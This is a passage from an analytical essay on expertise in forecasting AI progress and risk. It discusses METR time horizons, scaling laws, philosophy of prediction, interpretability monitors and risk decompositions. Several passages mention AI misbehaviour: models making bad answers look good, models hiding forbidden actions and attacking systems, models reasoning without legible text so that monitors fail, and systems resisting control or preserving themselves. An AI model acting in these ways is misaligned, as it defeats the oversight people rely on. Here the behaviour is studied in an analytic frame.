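According to the report passage reproduced in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to such temperatures. Real bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.

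The sceptic's first premise is therefore too strong. The physicists had no experience of nuclear explosions, but an established theory covered the case. In 1938 Teller and George Gamow had shown how to calculate rates of fusion inside stars, and nitrogen nuclei at a given temperature obey the same laws in a star as in a fireball. The theory also showed which unmeasured quantities mattered and roughly how large they could be, so the physicists could choose values that exaggerated the danger and still get a reassuring answer. In the 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller's team had assumed.

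The physicists' position before the first test was weaker than this suggests. Wiescher and Langanke say that nobody could rule out ignition without measurements of fusion, and even in 1946 Teller's team called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) adds that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the scientists had a motive to conclude that the bomb was safe. Ord would have liked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead.

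Ord also points to a similar calculation that went wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They knew more about fusion than Teller's team had in 1942, and they had spent longer on the calculation. But their task was harder, because they had to predict the size of the explosion, whereas Teller's team only had to show that the energy gain stayed below a limit. Exaggerating the danger gave Teller's team some room for error, but it would not have protected them against a reaction they had failed to consider, which was the mistake the Castle Bravo designers made.

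Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, draw a general lesson from such cases. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument being sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

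An argument can fail in its theory, in its model of the particular case or in its calculations. Castle Bravo's designers understood the physics but left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the earth failed in its theory. His figure of 20 to 40 million years, calculated from the way the earth loses heat, was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the earth. Kelvin also seemed to have an established theory that covered his case, so having one makes expertise about an absent object possible but doesn't guarantee it.

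### Whether any theory covers superhuman AI

The first premise is more defensible as the claim that expertise requires either direct experience with a kind of thing or a well-tested theory that covers it. The sceptic can then reply, mostly correctly, that no such theory covers superhuman AI. Decision theory describes what an ideally rational agent with given goals would do, but nobody has shown that training will produce such agents, or how to calculate what goals they would have. Avin (2024) notes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that people have often wrongly predicted which tasks would be easy for machines. These errors would be surprising if people had a theory of intelligence as good as physicists' theory of fusion.

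Ord and colleagues thought that the chance of a flawed argument matters mainly when the calculated probability is tiny. That is true if flaws are rare, but arguments about superhuman AI may well be flawed more often than not. Suppose an argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and has an even chance of being unsound. The overall probability is then 5% plus half the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. The total could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, so the calculation does little to narrow the estimate.

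*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on assessing risks in public, suggests that this difference between AI and better understood technologies is only one of degree. It points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers must often rely on imprecise expert judgements. This is a good reason not to ignore warnings about AI just because nobody can attach a precise probability to them. But the *Challenger* engineers had worked on the shuttle's rockets, and they were worried about launching them in colder weather than before. They had plenty of experience with the kind of technology they were judging, so a difference of degree can still be very large.

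Theory settles a few narrow questions about AI systems, however capable they become. If people encrypt a message with a secret, truly random key as long as the message, and use the key only once, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the encrypted text. Computer scientists have also proved that no test can correctly classify the behaviour of every possible program, although a test could still work on the programs that people actually write. Someone who understands these proofs has expertise about systems that nobody has built, but only about what such systems, or the people checking them, cannot do.

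### When a future system is the same kind of thing as a present one

The second premise assumes that superhuman AI would be a different kind of thing from today's AI. Whether it would be depends on what someone is trying to predict. A superhuman system trained on the same sort of chips as today's models would be the same kind of thing for estimating electricity use, but not for predicting whether people could catch its mistakes, because they can do that only while they understand its work.

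Physicists faced a similar problem when critics suggested that a particle accelerator might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole earth into strange matter. They first replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had been hitting the moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator could produce, and the moon was still there. But Ord and colleagues note that a clump made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed and probably interact with nothing, whereas one made in an accelerator, where particles meet head-on, could be moving slowly. Physicists therefore turned to collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any dangerous clumps from these would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, so the number of exploding stars limits how common such clumps can be.

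Even then, the physicists overlooked that the earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Two other researchers noticed this after an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States had been running for five years. A corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The physicists could look for relevant differences, and repair the argument when they found one, because they knew which properties of a collision might matter.

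AI researchers can have some expertise about systems that have not been built, because a finding about today's models should carry over to a future system if whatever explains the finding is still there. For example, training a model on people's approval rewards answers that merely look good to them. The training method causes this, so it should persist in more capable systems trained the same way. It may get worse, since a more capable system would be better at making bad answers look good. By contrast, researchers can sometimes catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, but this is less certain to carry over. It depends on models continuing to write their reasoning in a form that people can follow, which could change at any time.

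Researchers often don't know what explains a finding. The method Anthropic tested for reducing deception still worked on a larger model, but a method could work at every model size until systems become more capable than the people checking them, and then fail.

Researchers can partly imitate this situation by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. If a method works across many such pairs, that is some reason to expect it to work when people are the weaker party. The evidence is limited, because a superhuman system might have some ability that none of the tested models had, and nobody knows in advance which abilities matter. Present systems and superhuman ones are therefore alike enough for some expertise to carry over, but researchers know much less than the accelerator physicists about where their expertise stops applying.

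### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had a different reason for doubting that anyone can foresee this kind of future. He was attacking historicism, by which he meant the view that social scientists can discover the laws of history and use them to predict its course. His argument, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets it out, begins like this:

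1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is the important one, and Popper defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would no longer be future knowledge. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends the argument against some critics but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. This is plausible, because the first premise is a general claim about what drives history.

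Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery. If AI needs a new training method to outperform the best human researchers, nobody can describe that method in full today, because anyone who could would already have discovered it. People can still know that something will happen when they don't know how. Someone who plays chess against a modern computer can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

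The history of the atomic bomb shows how much someone can foresee about a technology before the discovery it depends on. Ord recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He realised that if a neutron could set off a reaction that released more neutrons, the process would grow exponentially and might have military uses, so he kept the idea secret. He did not know that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, which Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938. When the news became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

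In 1933 Szilard could say what would follow from a discovery of the right kind, but he had no good way to predict when it would come, or whether it would. Popper's argument doesn't show that such dates are impossible to predict. Many small discoveries may add up to the steady kind of progress that Armstrong and Sotala thought people predict fairly well, even though no one can foresee any of the individual discoveries. Forecasters who extrapolate measured trends rely on this.

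This is also a problem for safety research. A system more capable than people might get round a safety method in ways that no person has discovered. Researchers can't list those ways, so to be sure the method will hold, they would need a proof that covers every possible strategy, as the proof about encryption does.

### Nordmann's criticism of "if and then"

Szilard's claim about chain reactions started with an "if". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that people easily overlook such conditions in debates on nanotechnology and human enhancement. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes statements that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, the speaker treats the technology as inevitable. Nordmann calls this a "foreshortening of the conditional".

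In one of his examples, about immortality, he accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He calls this conditional "true and perfectly legitimate". In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing is already complicit in murder. The speaker has moved from what would follow if the research succeeded to what people must do today, without giving any reason to expect success.

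Nordmann also objects to treating something as likely because nobody can show it is impossible. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could turn out to be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Bostrom's wording is more careful than Nordmann allows, since considering a possibility doesn't mean expecting it. But Nordmann is right that we can't tell from uncertainty alone how much attention a possibility deserves.

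Critics of research on AI risk have taken up his argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many gave dates and probabilities for events while barely covering the preconditions for them. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues argue that people can judge how plausible such futures are but cannot prove or disprove them.

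The review is good evidence of a fault in the academic literature but weaker evidence about AI safety research in general, because it covers only papers that two databases listed in September 2024, and much of the field's work appears on forums or as preprints. The claim that people can judge only a scenario's plausibility seems too strong, since a scenario that runs to 2100 may include steps that researchers can test now.

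Scenario exercises may make it easier to forget that claims about unbuilt technology are conditional. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* describes how futurists often switch from asking how probable an outcome is to asking what its impact would be. This switch avoids some errors of judgement but is open to many biases. A vivid scenario with no probability attached doesn't remind readers that it may never happen.

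Foreshortening is a mistake about probability. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that people will build superhuman AI this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, should put the risk from this source at 10%. Someone who foreshortens forgets the first condition and overestimates the risk at 20%. A reader who accepts a safety report's figure of one in a billion, forgetting that it holds only if the report's argument is sound, makes a similar mistake but underestimates the risk.

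The best reply to Nordmann is to keep the "if" and assess the conditional itself. Szilard was right about what would follow from the right kind of reaction, and would have been right even if no such reaction existed. Without predicting whether a technology will arrive, people can ask whether the "if" is clear enough to be useful, whether the consequence follows, and whether they can test any step on something that already exists. Avin, who thinks that no method can reliably predict AI's future, still sees value in exploring several possible futures because it makes surprises less likely.

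But the safest conditional claims tend to be the least informative. If a system has a goal and understands that being switched off would prevent it from achieving that goal, then it has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is nearly true by definition, but it leaves open the harder question of whether training will produce systems that have goals in this sense. The claim that people will lose control of AI if it outperforms the best researchers is much more informative, but it depends on many intermediate steps, and someone can be an expert on one of them without being an expert on the whole claim.

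Nordmann's complaint is also weaker against AI than it was in 2007, when he gave human-level AI as an example of an "incredible" future. He thought people were right to worry about global warming because they had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real. AI systems now do some AI research, and METR has measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving. This evidence makes human-level AI more credible, but it doesn't show what would happen if it were built.

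### How much expertise each test question allows

The sceptic's argument works against some claims to expertise about AI's future but not others:

| | Present systems | Conditionals | Limits set by theory | The question as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Yes | Rarely needed | Hardly any | Yes, while new models resemble old ones |
| Researcher question | Yes, on which research tasks AI can do | Yes, on how much a given advance would speed up research | Hardly any | Not on the year, unless measured trends can supply it |
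| Catastrophe question | Yes, on how today's models misbehave | On single steps | A few | None on the overall probability |
| Safety-method question | Yes, on what works now | Yes, where researchers know what a method relies on | Yes, for methods with proofs | Sometimes, and more often that a method will fail |

The model with the best score on a benchmark twelve months from now may not exist yet, but it will probably be the same kind of model as today's. The sceptic's argument therefore hardly affects the benchmark question, unless someone discovers a very different way of training models during the year.

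The most defensible expertise on the researcher question is knowledge of what follows from given assumptions. Cotra, for example, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if labour and computing power matter about equally. An economist could check that reasoning without an opinion on when AI will overtake people.

People can also be experts on particular steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether a model with certain abilities could break into a certain kind of computer system. But the overall probability of catastrophe also depends on systems that no theory covers, so the sceptic is right that nobody is an expert on that probability.

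Researchers can know more about whether safety methods will work on future systems than the sceptic would expect, although most of what they can know is which methods will fail. A researcher who knows that a method relies on reading a model's written reasoning can say with confidence that the method will not work on a system that writes nothing down. To say that a method will work, researchers would need a proof that holds however capable the system is, and even a proof covers only the situation it describes. No system can break a properly encrypted message, for example, but a sufficiently persuasive one might talk somebody into handing over the key.

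## Predicting and explaining: whether knowing how AI works licenses forecasts

When physicists calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, they relied on the same theory that explained how stars shine. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction always go together in this way. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), they argued that the two have the same logical form:

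1. State a general law, such as that water expands when it freezes.
2. State the particular conditions, such as that a sealed pipe was full of water on a night of hard frost.
3. Deduce the event, which is that the pipe bursts.

According to what philosophers call the symmetry thesis, explaining and predicting differ only in timing. An argument that explains why a pipe burst could have been used beforehand to predict that it would.

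Hempel later split the thesis into two claims. The first is that anyone who can fully explain an event could have predicted it, given the same information in time. The second is that anyone who can properly predict an event can also explain it. Hempel defended the first claim but doubted the second. A doctor who sees small white spots inside a child's cheek, for example, can predict that the child is about to come down with measles, but the spots don't explain the disease.

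If Hempel was right about explanation, people who understand how AI improves should be able to forecast it. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against him in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959). In one of Scriven's examples, a biologist can explain why the animals that could swim survived when the sea flooded their habitat, even if nobody could have foreseen the flood. His other well-known example is paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with syphilis never get it, so a doctor who predicted it would usually be wrong.

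Hempel replied that the biologist could have predicted that swimmers would do better if a flood came. This is fair, although such a prediction couldn't be used to work out when to expect the flood. He also said that syphilis is only part of the explanation of paresis, since something else must distinguish the few who develop it. That reply saves the thesis, but only by implying that very few explanations in biology or history are complete. Most explanations of AI progress are also incomplete in this sense, so being able to give one doesn't show that a person can forecast.

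### Why a false model can predict better than a true one

The statistician Galit Shmueli found a different reason to separate the two. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), she pointed out that even a model containing all the right causes can predict worse than a simpler model that leaves some out. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

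Prediction error has three parts: noise, which no model can remove; bias, which comes from having the wrong model; and estimation variance, which comes from estimating the model's parameters from limited data. People who want to explain something try to eliminate bias, whereas those who want to predict it may accept some bias if doing so reduces estimation variance by more, because they care about the total error.

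Suppose two unrelated causes, both measured in standard deviations, affect an outcome, and the weaker one has an effect of size *β*. Leaving out the weaker cause adds *β*² to the expected error. Including it means estimating *β* from *n* observations, which adds about *σ*²/*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. If *β* is 0.2 and *σ* is 1, the model that leaves out the weaker cause is false but predicts better when there are fewer than about 25 observations.

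People who forecast AI often have fewer observations than that. In a January update to its measurements, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 AI models. With 14 observations and the same noise, including a cause would improve the forecast only if its effect were at least 0.27. A straight line through the data could therefore forecast better than a correct account of how chips, money, algorithms and researchers combine to produce progress.

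### Predictive and explanatory expertise

These arguments suggest treating predictive and explanatory expertise as separate. People have predictive expertise in a domain if their forecasts are much more accurate than most people's. They have explanatory expertise if they are much better than most people at identifying the causes of events there and at saying what would have happened if those causes had been different.

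Babylonian astronomers had predictive but not explanatory expertise about lunar eclipses. They knew from their records that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years, but not that the earth's shadow causes them. Seismologists, by contrast, can explain an earthquake by the build-up and release of strain along a fault, but they can't predict the month of the next one.

Karnofsky relied on much the same distinction between predicting and explaining when he compared forecasting AI to running an election model rather than to political science. His comparison leaves open whether expertise in explaining AI improves forecasts of it.

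### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known quantitative regularity in AI is the scaling law. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure how badly it does so. This measure is the loss, and lower is better. A scaling law relates it to the amount of computing, *C*, that the developers used:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*.

Here *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term *aC*^(−*b*) is the part of the loss that more computing power can reduce. Researchers find *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the curve to models they have already trained.

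If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. Halving it takes 2^20 (roughly a million) times as much.

Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the inputs that have real predictive signal, because the curves have held up regularly. But a scaling law is more like the Babylonian cycle than the theory of fusion. Researchers have proposed reasons why loss falls along such a curve, but they use the curve because it fits, whichever reason is right.

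The law also predicts only the loss, so we can't tell from an 11% cut whether the new model will be able to find a bug in a large program or plan an experiment. Forecasting those abilities requires connecting them to the loss, either by fitting another curve or by explaining how better text prediction produces them.

### What the loss leaves out

Loss has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities as training methods have changed. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use loss and other measurements to set shared limits on how far they advance before they can understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.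 But it leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists several OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
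|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a clear margin, yet o1 and o3 both score higher. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Forecasting these scores from loss alone would have put the models in the wrong order, and someone who knew how the companies trained them would at least have known that loss didn't capture everything that affects the scores.

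Kaplan also reports that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. If better algorithms make each unit of computing count *k* times as much, the loss in the scaling law becomes *a*(*kC*)^(−*b*) + *c*, and a forecaster has to predict *k* as well as *C*. Forecasters can partly predict the growth of *C* from spending on chips, but the growth of *k* depends on discoveries, so they mostly have to extrapolate it from the past.

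### Two extrapolations of METR's time horizon

METR's time-horizon trend avoids some of these problems because it measures what models can do, regardless of how they gained the ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model's time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

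If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to about 270 in a year. METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach only about 90 hours. In forty-hour weeks, the two forecasts are nearly seven weeks and just over two. After two years they would be nearly ten times apart, at about 2,700 and 290 hours.

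METR's own figures allow other choices too:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon twelve months after 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | about 90 hours |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | about 190 hours |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | about 460 hours |
| November 2026 report | about 3.6 months | about 270 hours |

The measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as the starting year. For models since 2023, METR found that it was 165 days with its old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one.

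Other uncertainties affect the size of the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the figures for how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Today's estimated horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

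Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in the trend was easier to achieve than it looks.

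### Whether mechanisms help to choose between 90 and 270 hours

The mechanisms that matter for this choice are the causes of progress, such as what companies spend on each kind of training. A person can understand these without knowing what happens inside a model.

One explanation of the faster rate favours the lower forecast. Epoch AI dates a speedup in its capability index to April 2024 and one in METR's time horizons to October 2024, and notes that they roughly coincide with the growing use of reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches half, it can at most double it that way. If shifting compute to reinforcement learning caused the speedup, progress should fall back towards the older rate.

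A second explanation supports 270 hours or more. If AI is causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, as METR thinks, better systems should speed up the research even more. Mowshowitz, summarising the assessment, says METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Cotra suggested a third, which concerns the tasks. A month-long project usually splits into parts that different people can do, whereas a one-hour job, such as fixing a bug, is hard to share out because each step depends on the one before. If most long projects can be split this way, AI systems that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might be able to work in teams on projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon would rise sharply around that point. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take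 two months.

All three explanations are plausible, and all could be partly true. Choosing between the forecasts requires knowing how large each effect is, and the people closest to the evidence disagree about this. According to METR, even Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions.

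A forecaster who knows the mechanisms still has a better idea of what to look for. An Anthropic employee who knows what share of compute goes to reinforcement learning can judge better than outsiders how much room is left for that share to grow. The faster rate seems somewhat more likely over the next few months, because the acceleration has been measured and the expected slowdown is so far only an inference. For a whole year, spreading one's probability over the full range would be wiser than picking either number.

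### The argument for reasoning from mechanisms

No one can predict when a trend will end from the trend alone. The clock speeds of computer processors rose exponentially for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s, because faster chips would have produced more heat than anyone could cheaply remove. The earlier speeds gave no sign of this, but engineers who understood why chips heat up had reason to expect it.

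Understanding the mechanism behind a trend also helps people judge how far the trend applies. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so people who understand it would expect faster gains in coding and mathematics than in tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results that fit this expectation. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

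Extending METR's trend to all work could produce forecasts that are far off. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the ratios don't show that METR's measurements were wrong, but they do show how important it is to know why a trend holds before extending it to other tasks.

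Forecasters who reason from mechanisms can also foresee a kind of change that hasn't begun. *AI 2027* described AI speeding up AI research before any graph showed it. Yet the timing surprised the same forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration that METR found "very unexpected", although by their calculation it is only five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They had since moved their forecasts to later dates. As recently as August, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this in 2027.

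### The argument for extrapolating trends

People who forecast AI progress by reasoning from mechanisms have often done worse than they would have by extending the past trend. At the start of 2025, there was a good mechanistic argument for very fast progress, because companies were about to scale up reinforcement learning enormously. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought this might produce an eight-hour time horizon by that August. The companies did scale it up, but this sped up progress less than Greenblatt had thought it might, and there was no large jump. The horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

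Shmueli's argument explains why this happens. Forecasting from mechanisms requires estimating the strength of each cause, and the errors in those estimates add up. A trend already reflects the combined effect of every cause, even those nobody has thought of. This may be partly why simple extrapolation did at least as well as individual participants in the 2022 tournament, and why Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, did worse than his "foxes".

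Surveys of AI researchers support the same conclusion. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the forecasts that researchers made in 2016, and again in 2022, for 32 milestones. The 2016 group did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than forecast and six later. The 2022 group predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that had been reached, and eight of those fell outside its 90% confidence range. Three had already been reached when the survey went out. ChatGPT met five more about three months later, and the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

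These researchers knew how the systems worked, but that knowledge didn't make them good forecasters. However, they probably weren't reasoning from mechanisms. Alexander noticed that the typical predicted date slipped by three years in the six years between the surveys. Many respondents may just have picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. The surveys are therefore better evidence against relying on general familiarity with AI than against careful causal argument.

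Defenders of extrapolation have a harder problem in choosing which trend to extend. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. At METR's three doubling times, the horizon would have reached roughly 17, 37 or 91 hours a year after the model's release. METR reported 27 hours in November 2026, though the comparison is rough because it had switched to harder tasks by then. Even so, no trend was the obvious one to extend, and people who prefer a recent trend to a longer one usually assume that something about the causes has changed. Cotra faced this choice when she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20, but she thought progress might have sped up.

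For forecasts of a year or less, a measured trend is the better starting point, and anyone who departs from it because of a mechanism should be able to say how large the effect will be. Mechanisms matter more in longer forecasts, because the causes of the trend have more time to change. They also matter more when the question isn't about the thing measured. Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to outperforming the best human researchers, and the catastrophe question has no trend to extend.

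### Why safety methods need explanations

Another reason the safety-method question depends on explanation is that using a safety method means intervening in a system. People can use a barometer to predict a storm, but holding its needle still won't prevent one. Similarly, a pattern in a model's behaviour may help people predict what the model will do without helping them predict what will happen once they train the pattern away.

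The most ambitious way to get the necessary explanation is to work out what every part of a model does. This was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, and that the team has moved from this goal towards work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, when its team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which it could measure its progress.

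This change of course by two leading teams is good evidence that present methods won't produce a complete explanation soon. It is weaker evidence that such an explanation is unattainable, since Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs people to investigate why.

The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. Such a monitor is closer to Shmueli's predictive model than to an explanation. It is useful if it flags bad behaviour, even if its text describes poorly what the model is doing. But a monitor tested only against past behaviour may stop working when models change, and people need some idea of why it works to anticipate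 this.

Even a partial explanation of how AI works can help with forecasting, as the monitoring of models' written reasoning shows. Researchers knew that this monitoring depends on models writing out their steps, so they could expect it to catch less as models came to need written steps less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

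## Questions that draw on many fields at once

Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends not only on how AI systems work but also on who can use the most powerful ones, what governments do about them, and how well people can defend themselves. Someone who could explain exactly how an AI system works would therefore know only part of the answer. This is a composite question, one that depends on several sub-questions from different fields and on how they combine. Specialists may be able to answer some of the sub-questions, but it is less clear who could be an expert on the combination.

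### Two ways to break down the catastrophe question

In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked experts to give probabilities for four statements. All of them assume that there is no relevant change in regulation or in the structure of society:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system (one that outperforms people at a vast range of tasks) at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
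- B: If A is true, somebody will deliberately instruct such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: If A is true, somebody will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: If A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

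P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

The middle part is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.3, C 0.2 and D 0.5. The middle part is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the risk is 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.5, or 17.6%. Changing only P(D) to 0.2 raises the risk to about 28%, and changing it to 0.8 lowers the risk to about 7%.

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask about A, but B is partly about criminals and terrorists, and D is about computer security, public health and the competence of governments. A researcher could be exactly right about A and still get the total wrong by a factor of four by guessing poorly about D. Bengio says the poll requires a background in several fields, not just AI.

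The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) started from the other end in *AI Survival Stories*, by asking how humanity might survive. They analyse an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises is false, and there are two main ways for each to fail:

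- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The difficulty is that AI has been improving quickly, with a great deal of money and talent behind it.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, although each country and company would gain by continuing.
- Alignment: powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. But they may compete with people for resources, and may resist people's plans to control them.
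- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that do want to destroy us. Every safety tool depends on something fallible, such as a human operator, and small risks add up. A risk of 0.1% a year becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years.

Each of these is a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of that, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probability that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They work through several imaginary people's estimates of how likely each layer is to succeed:

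| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Fan of alignment | Fan of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on how likely each layer is to fail, but by a factor of 6,561 on how likely humanity is to be destroyed. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's view is unreasonable, because every layer faces serious difficulties. A low estimate of the total risk requires a lot of confidence. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that extremely powerful AI will be built can put the risk at 5% only if they are 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work.

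### What the two breakdowns can be used for

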